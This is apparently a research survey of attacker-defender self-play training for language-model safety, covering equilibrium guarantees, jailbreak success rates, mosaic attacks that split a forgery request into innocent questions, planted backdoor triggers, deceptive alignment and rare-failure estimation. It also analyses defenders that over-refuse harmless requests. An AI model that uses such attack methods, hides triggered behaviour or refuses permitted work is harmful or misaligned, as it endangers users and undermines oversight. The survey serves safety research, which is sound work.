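Such equilibria exist. Suppose the attacker can send either a request for bomb-making instructions, where the best safe score is 0, or a harmless chemistry question, where a good answer scores 1. In one equilibrium, the attacker always sends the bomb request and the defender always refuses it, but the defender would answer the chemistry question dangerously half the time. Its expected score on that question would be 0, so the attacker gains nothing by asking it. The defender gains nothing by improving its answer, because the attacker never asks the question.

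The bound is tightest for prompts where no safe answer can score above 0, such as plainly harmful requests. For these prompts, even a small chance of an unsafe answer makes the expected score negative, so the defender must answer safely every time.

Wen and colleagues close the gap by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium. The defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends, and the careless answer to the chemistry question breaks this rule. Wen and colleagues assume only that some safe fallback, such as a refusal, scores at least 0. If an answer the defender sometimes gives scored less, replacing it with the fallback would raise the expected score on that prompt, so every answer the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe. They describe the guarantee of Liu and colleagues as safety only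 in expectation. That guarantee does average over the defender's random choice of words, but it holds for each prompt separately, not just on average over the attacker's prompts.

### Refusing everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) points out that a defender can be safe at equilibrium and still be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can score above 0, and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't gain by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's score below 0, so this is an equilibrium. The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and gives the best safe answer to all others. Both defenders score 0 against this attacker, so training on these scores doesn't favor the useful one.

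La Malfa and colleagues prove that if the attacker changes a share δ of its prompts, the defender's best achievable average score moves by at most 2δ. If the attacker replaced 1 per cent of its prompts with harmless ones, a defender that refuses everything would give up at most 0.02 points.

A follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), extends the result to conversations. It shares several authors with the earlier work and two with Self-RedTeam. The paper studies a game that scores only conversations with a harmful aim. In that game, a defender that refuses everything gets the highest possible score against every attacker, so it is in equilibrium with any attack strategy. The paper proposes treating safety as a condition rather than the goal, and looking among the defenders that never fail for the one that is most helpful in the worst case.

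Self-RedTeam's actual rewards differ from those in the theorem, and they rule out the refusing defender. The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f otherwise. Refusing a harmless request therefore earns h − f, while a safe answer would earn h + f.

The guarantee for this game is stronger than the published theorem. At any equilibrium, the defender must earn at least its overall average on every prompt, or the attacker would switch to a prompt where the defender earns less. The highest possible total is h + f on every prompt, harmful or harmless. The defender's best reply to whatever the attacker sends earns that much, so its equilibrium average is h + f, and it must earn h + f on all the other prompts too. It therefore always refuses harmful requests and safely answers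 harmless ones. This argument leaves out the small extra rewards for format and for keeping the request's original intent.

Liu and colleagues instead add these extras to the theory as limits on which strategies the players may use. Their defender must not refuse harmless requests, and they state that the theorem carries over unchanged. But step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The step still works if the allowed defenders include one that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest safely.

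The always-refuse equilibrium is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee of useful models, but a weak objection to Self-RedTeam's training, because half of the starting requests there are harmless. The Self-RedTeam models still answered most harmless requests.

### Safe according to the judge, one answer at a time

In all these results, "safe" means that the judge scores the answer as safe. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, a defender at equilibrium may give such answers without penalty, and the attacker gets no reward for eliciting them.

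To check whether their gains came from fooling one judge, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model again, replacing their usual judge, a classifier called WildGuard, with Qwen3Guard. The new model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, by 4 per cent on average. If the defender had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes, changing the judge should have made it look worse on the tests that WildGuard scores. This is decent evidence against overfitting to one judge, though it doesn't rule out mistakes that both judges make.

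Scoring one answer at a time can also miss what *Reflections and Fragments* calls a mosaic attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into questions that are each innocent. In one of the paper's experiments, an attacker who wanted help with forging documents asked which cotton fibres and security threads official paper usually contains. A student could ask the same question. A defender that sees only the current question must either refuse the student or sometimes help the forger, so it can't be both perfectly safe and useful. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, because the revealing question may have come earlier. An equilibrium of the one-prompt game therefore guarantees nothing about conversations, even with a perfect judge.

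### Whether training gets there

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence". It doesn't give the number of games needed or rule out that training cycles forever. Even in small games with a known solution, some coevolutionary algorithms cycle or need exponential time. Wen and colleagues say that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so MAGIC's alternating training only approximates it.

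Subgame perfection is especially hard to reach this way, because it concerns answers to prompts the attacker never sends, and training rewards the defender only for answers to prompts it receives. A model may still behave well on other prompts if it generalises, but the game itself does not reward it for doing so. Learners in Reciprocal LeadingOnes have the same problem with a challenge that no opponent sets.

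Self-RedTeam's training stops after 200 steps, whether or not the players have reached an equilibrium. By then the defender was giving harmless answers to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training was approaching the safe region the theory predicts. But the defender would do equally well against an attacker that had stopped finding weaknesses, as MAGIC's had. PAIR, which sends single prompts as the theorem's game allows, still succeeded against the trained 7-billion-parameter model 18.5 per cent of the time, down from 30.5 per cent. A defender at equilibrium would have stopped all of these attacks, apart from cases on which the judges disagree.

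*Reflections and Fragments* checks this more directly. It trained an attacker and a defender from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three-message conversations, then tested every pairing of trained and untrained players on 1,040 harmful requests.

| Attack success rate | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

Both players improved, but the trained attacker still succeeded in about one conversation in nine, and at equilibrium it would never succeed. The defender also refused 7.4 per cent of harmless requests, up from 2.1 per cent, so some of its extra safety came from refusing more, a small step towards the useless equilibrium.

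### One set of weights for both roles

La Malfa and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles, as Self-RedTeam does, weakens the attacker, and that the theorem requires two players that can change independently.

After a failed attack, training makes the defender's safe answer more likely and the attacker's prompt less likely. After a successful attack, it makes the prompt more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. If the attacker and defender are separate models, these changes drive an arms race. If one model plays both roles, the changes act on the same weights, and a change that helps one role may harm the other.

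Write g_A for the change in the weights that would most improve the attacker, g_D for the one that would most improve the defender, and η for the size of the training step. (Each covers only the probabilities of that role's own words. Otherwise the two would cancel exactly, since one side's gain is the other's loss.) If training takes a step in the direction g_D, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

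η × (g_A · g_D).

The product in brackets is positive if the two directions partly agree and negative if they partly oppose each other. If it is negative, every improvement in the defender makes the attacker a little worse. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to settle into a "stagnant middle ground", where it avoids prompts it already handles well and doesn't look for stronger attacks.

The formula shows how the two roles could interfere, but not how much they do. The product could be close to zero, because the model gets different instructions in each role and may use largely different weights for them. Avoiding prompts the defender already handles isn't a fault in itself, since any sensible attacker drops attacks that fail. Liu and colleagues scale each role's rewards separately before updating the model, which they found critical for learning from opposite signals.

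### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play as a remedy. It freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. The two roles then affect each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the added weights are about 2 per cent of the total, and training takes five hours on three graphics processors. Training two full models, as Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues do, also keeps the roles separate but takes much more memory.

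The separate attackers were stronger. La Malfa and colleagues gave the trained attackers 100 harmful requests to disguise and sent the results to the untrained model. With 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacker succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the separate one 35 per cent. With 7 billion, the rates were 9 and 24 per cent. Part of the gap at the smaller size arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of writing one.

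La Malfa and colleagues also matched each method's attackers with the other method's defenders. The separate attackers succeeded 17 and 18 per cent of the time at the two sizes, while the Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6 per cent of the time at both. The researchers conclude that the defender with shared weights is much more permissive. But the attackers already differed in strength against the same untrained model, so we can't tell from this tournament how much of the gap is due to the defenders.

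The defenders' results on standard tests depend on model size. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates, where lower is better. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests with ready-made attacks, and XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
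| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 93.2% | 95.2% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy on reasoning tests | 67.1% | 73.8% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 87.8% | 87.4% |

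At 3 billion parameters, separate adapters beat the shared model on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests, including three that the table leaves out. At 7 billion, each method won on three measures and they tied on one. At 14 billion, the shared model won on five of the seven. Separate adapters also kept more of the smaller models' reasoning ability, probably because they change so few weights rather than because they keep the roles apart.

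Self-RedTeam adjusts all of the model's weights, while the new method adjusts only a few, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of role separation. Training one adapter shared by both roles would have isolated it, but La Malfa and colleagues don't report such a test. If a weak attacker were Self-RedTeam's main problem, one would also expect the stronger attackers to produce better defenders, but at 14 billion parameters they didn't.

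The adapters were also unstable. With the larger of two adapter sizes, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the 7-billion model answered fell from 90.4 to 3.2 per cent between steps 50 and 100. La Malfa and colleagues report the best settings they found for each model, so the table probably overstates their method's performance somewhat. They also give two figures for the 7-billion model on XSTest, 88.4 per cent in the main results and 91.5 per cent in a later breakdown. Only the second supports their claim that the trained model answers more harmless questions than the untrained one, which answered 91.2 per cent.

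### Measuring the conflict

The follow-up paper measured how far the two roles' updates oppose each other. The researchers ran 250 conversations that started from harmful requests and 250 that started from harmless ones. For each conversation, they calculated the weight update implied by each role's rewards, then took the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A cosine of −1 means the updates are exactly opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated.

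They did this for the untrained Qwen3.6 model playing both roles and for the trained attacker and defender, each with its own adapter. For the trained pair, they also calculated what the updates would have been if both had acted on the original model's weights.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful conversations with a negative cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model in both roles | −0.00998 | −0.00663 | 66% |
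| Trained pair, as if on shared weights | −0.00505 | −0.00738 | 60% |
| Trained pair, on their own adapters | −0.00012 | −0.00005 | 53% |

Unrelated updates would give a negative cosine about half the time, and the statistical tests leave little doubt that the updates to shared weights do conflict. The figures on separate adapters are indistinguishable from zero, but they matter less than they seem to, because updates to different weights can't cancel whatever the angle between them.

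But the conflict is small. By the formula above, if both updates are equally large, a cosine of −0.01 means that a defender step makes the attacker lose about 1 per cent of what it would gain from an attacker step. When the researchers added the two updates, about 0.9 per cent of the combined update, measured by its squared length, cancelled out.

Two further measurements, which point in opposite directions, make the result harder to apply to Self-RedTeam. In these conversations, the players received rewards after every message. With a reward only for the final verdict, which is closer to how Self-RedTeam works, the cosine on harmful requests was −0.057, nearly six times as large. But the attacker's update from one conversation and the defender's update from a different one did not conflict on average (+0.00095). A real training step adds up updates from many conversations, and the researchers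 don't report the cosine for such sums. They also didn't train a shared model of this size to see whether its attacker ended up weaker.

They also tested whether the conflict comes from the rewards or from the two kinds of text. When each update made a role's own words more likely regardless of the result, the cosine was +0.059. So writing attacks and answering them seem to draw on some of the same abilities, and the conflict seems to come from the opposing rewards. The shared abilities may be why sharing weights sometimes helps, as in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*.

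*Reflections and Fragments* also proves that when the attacker and defender have separate adapters, a small enough defender update improves the defender's expected score against the current attacker. The attacker's simultaneous update can't undo this gain by changing the defender's weights, but it can still undo it by finding a better attack. The paper notes that this result doesn't imply safety, robustness or convergence to an equilibrium.

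Separate players can also settle on too few attacks, as in Wallace and colleagues' early experiments with a single defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation and found that their reinforcement learning method tends to make the attacks less varied during training.

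## How far the exponential result applies to language models

No published theorem gives an exponential lower bound for training language models against attacks. Benford and Lehre proved their bound for Reciprocal LeadingOnes and its relabelled versions, under conditions that language-model training mostly doesn't meet. The two settings can be compared by treating the defender as the learner, each attack as an opponent and the judge's verdict as the result of a game.

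### Random prompts

The theorem draws each opponent uniformly from all possible strategies. The literal equivalent for a language model would be a string of random tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows nearly 5 × 10^93 strings of 20 tokens, almost all of them gibberish.

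Real training prompts come from people or from other models, so they are mostly readable and usually have a purpose. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write prompts that might get a model to explain how to make dangerous substances, and sampled 100,000 for each substance.

Prompts from a frozen attacker contain plausible attacks far more often than random strings do. But they may never contain other kinds of attack, such as the unreadable strings that GCG finds, and in that case more sampling doesn't help. A frozen attacker can therefore be much better than the theorem's random opponents at finding some weaknesses but useless for finding others.

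How often a model fails also depends on which prompts one samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) examines replies that consume excessive computing resources, and its estimates of how often they occur vary substantially with the distribution of prompts. Rewording a request can also change the rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick anyone. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer the original harmfully about 5 times in a trillion, and the worst rewording 1.5 times in a thousand.

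### What the players know beforehand

Theorem 6.1 guarantees only that each algorithm is slow on some labelling of the right answers. A learner whose prior knowledge fits the actual labelling can be fast, and language models start with a lot of such knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, on ten tasks that were not used in training. In each task, the attacker had to make a coding agent leak data. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. General knowledge was enough for the easier attacks, but the harder ones required further training.

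The defender also has useful knowledge, so if it learns to refuse a request in one wording, it may refuse the same request in others. But Wu and Hilton note that training against attacks from one search method generally gives weak protection against attacks from another, and KataGo had to learn each variant of the cyclic attack separately.

The theorem's worst-case labelling is a better model of weaknesses planted on purpose than of accidental ones. An accidental weakness may well resemble others that the attacker knows about, but somebody who plants one can choose a weakness that the attacker, given what it knows, is unlikely to try.

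### Partial credit

The learner in the theorem is told only whether it won or lost each game and never sees the opponent's moves. In adversarial training, reinforcement learning adjusts the defender's behaviour on the prompt it has just answered. One successful attack therefore shows which answer needs to change, whereas a loss in Reciprocal LeadingOnes could come from any of the learner's answers.

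Attackers can get more feedback than just success or failure. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues score each reply by how close it comes to a maximally harmful answer, so a partial answer scores higher than a refusal. GPT-Red's query tool also often returns the probabilities of the defender's words. If a new draft of an attack raises the chance that the defender complies from 1 in a million to 1 in a thousand, the probabilities can show this after one query. An attacker that saw only successes and failures would need about a thousand queries to notice.

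Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how many queries attackers needed across seven models and several kinds of attack. Attackers who saw only the model's replies needed about a thousand. Those who also saw the probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen. In their theory, the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to the number of bits each query reveals.

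The same measure helps explain why Reciprocal LeadingOnes is so hard. Changing an answer that has r challenges after it shifts the win rate against random opponents by at most 1/2^r, so the result of one game gives at most 1/2^r bits of information about whether that answer is right. When 40 challenges follow the answer, this is less than a trillionth of a bit.

A graded score doesn't necessarily shorten the runtime. The general lemma behind Benford and Lehre's theorem allows results to be any numbers, and it still gives a long runtime if those results look nearly the same whichever answers are right. For example, a harmfulness score from 0 to 100 that stays at 0 until the attack fully succeeds is no more helpful than a win-or-loss result.

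### Mistakes that cost something immediately

In Reciprocal LeadingOnes, the opponent has to answer every remaining challenge correctly to benefit from a mistake. Most attacks on language models don't require this follow-up, because the judge penalises the defender for a single harmful reply. Even in GPT-Red's longer tasks, the defender continues alone after the attack, so the attacker needs no further skill.

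Conversations can come closer to the theorem. Suppose an attack needs five well-chosen messages in a row, and a frozen attacker gets each one right a tenth of the time. The attacker succeeds once in 100,000 conversations. If the attack needs ten messages, the attacker succeeds once in 10 billion. This is the same exponential growth, with the length of the conversation in place of the number of levels.

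However, the growth depends on the judge giving no score until the end of the conversation. If the judge also scores the intermediate replies, the attacker can learn the first message before it has mastered the second, as the players in *Reflections and Fragments* could when they received rewards after every message. An attacker that starts with some skill also succeeds at each step much more often than one time in ten. If it succeeds nine times in ten at each step, it succeeds in 35 per cent of ten-message conversations.

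### A failure that very few prompts trigger

The language model case closest to the theorem is a model that behaves well on almost every prompt and badly on a tiny set. Somebody may have planted the trigger for the bad behavior during training. Wu and Hilton also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is.

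Suppose the failure occurs only when k independent conditions all hold, and each holds in half of all random prompts. Then one random prompt in 2^k triggers the failure. One condition might be that the prompt contains an even number of words, and another that it mentions a date.

| Conditions (k) | Random prompts per failure, on average | Clean samples needed to rule out this rate | Tries needed with partial credit |
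| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,100 | 11 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 21 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion | 31 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 41 |

The third column uses a standard statistical rule. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that N random prompts produce no failures is (1 − p)^N, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. N prompts without a failure therefore give 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After a million such prompts, the rate could still be 3 in a million, over 3,000 times the rate of a trigger with 30 conditions. A million random prompts have only about one chance in a thousand of including that trigger, but a model with the trigger would fail about once a day if it received a billion random prompts a day.

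The last column assumes a score shows how many conditions a prompt meets. The attacker can then change one condition at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and reach the trigger in at most k + 1 tries. For k = 30, partial credit cuts the search from about a billion tries to at most 31.

Benford and Lehre's lemma gives a lower bound for a simplified version of this case. Let there be 2^k possible triggers, one for each combination of conditions. The defender must refuse prompts that match the trigger and answer all others, and each test uses one random prompt and returns a win or a loss. The lemma has two requirements:

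- **Similar results.** For any given defender, the chance of winning a test differs between two triggers by at most 2/2^k, because only prompts that match one of the two triggers can have different results.
- **No shared solutions.** A defender that is right for one trigger is wrong for every other.

The average chance of finding the right defender within t tests is then at most 3t/2^k, which is less than 0.3 per cent for k = 30 and a million tests.

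The second requirement fails if the judge scores only safety, because a defender that refuses everything is then right for every trigger. The bound applies only if the judge also scores usefulness. Even then, it doesn't cover a real language model facing a real attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. In ordinary text the conditions would also be correlated, so a trigger could be much more or much less common than 1 in 2^k.

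In one respect, the trigger is harder to learn than Reciprocal LeadingOnes. A learner that saw the moves in Reciprocal LeadingOnes could get all the right answers from one game, but a complete record of a clean conversation shows only that its prompt isn't the trigger. Better feedback helps only if the model's behaviour or internal state changes as a prompt gets closer to the trigger.

### The nearest published bounds

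Gaikwad's working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn from human preferences. It assumes that feedback is informative only in a rare share α of the situations the learner meets, and that the learner can decide when to ask for feedback but can't choose the situations. Under these conditions, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If α is one in a million and the informative answers are right 60 per cent of the time, the learner needs on the order of 12 million queries.

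The bound is exponential only if α shrinks exponentially, as it does for a trigger with k conditions. Gaikwad's theorem doesn't include an attacker, and the bound doesn't apply to one that can write its own prompts, because it can create the rare situations directly.

*Position* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes a broader claim. Informally, no alignment procedure that uses polynomial resources can both represent a large and varied population closely and stay robust against a rich set of attacks. This claim is about meeting all these goals at once, and it doesn't give a minimum number of games for adversarial training.

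Some theory suggests that the exponential result may not fully apply to language models. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) supports the claim in its title with a mathematical analysis and experiments. If training on short attacks also protects against long ones, the training doesn't have to search the much larger space of long attacks.

### Estimating failures before they happen

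Developers can sometimes estimate a failure rate far below 3/N. The methods rely on the kind of partial credit that the theorem excludes.

Jones and colleagues use the fact that a prompt which gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer if somebody sends it again. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A single reply is either harmful or not, but the probability can rise gradually from one prompt to the next. Their method has four steps:

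1. Sample up to 1,000 prompts and measure each one's elicitation probability.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a line that relates a transformed version of these probabilities to how rare such prompts are.
4. Extend the line to predict the most dangerous prompt among, say, 100,000.

When the method predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model, instead of sampling many complete answers.

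The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion would cover six. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. The method would fail if one prompt triggered the failure and all others had practically no chance of causing it, because the ten highest probabilities in the sample would give no information about that prompt.

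Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. They first showed that checking a single reply to each prompt can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

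To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, they alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the change using importance sampling. If the altered model gives some reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful replies.

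Others have since found different ways to concentrate on rare replies:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They regularly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies whose internal representations suggest that a failure is likely.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a method that retrains the model to make the failure more likely, without needing any examples of the failure to start from.
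- *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics.

Rare prompts are the harder problem and are closer to the trigger. Wu and Hilton studied them in models with one, two and four layers. Their "failure" was a harmless event in which the model chose one particular token as the next word, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 2^16 (65,536) model calls, too few for random sampling to produce most of these events even once.

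Their best methods used importance sampling, this time with a search for inputs that produce the chosen token. Another method, which needs no such search, records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

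*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching for inputs often finds none that produce the rarest events, and so estimates their probability as zero. This is the worst kind of error for a safety test. The method that combines activations avoids it, but tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't.

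Parulekar and Liu's method also works with activations. It splits a very rare event into a series of more common ones, in which the chosen token gets closer to being the model's first choice. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, given the step before, the event has a probability of one in a billion, yet no step is hard to observe. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the method beat Wu and Hilton's best activation-based method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

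These step-by-step estimates, like the attacker in the trigger example, need a score that rises before the failure occurs. Cryptographic theory allows triggers that no efficient search can find. However, Wu and Hilton point out that when a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, one can still estimate how often a given output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

Wu and Hilton suggest training the model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from a search for failing inputs, this is essentially ordinary adversarial training and misses the same failures. If it comes from the model's activations, training could in principle remove a failure that no attacker has ever triggered. Wu and Hilton didn't try this, and their activation-based estimates covered only single tokens in models of up to four layers.
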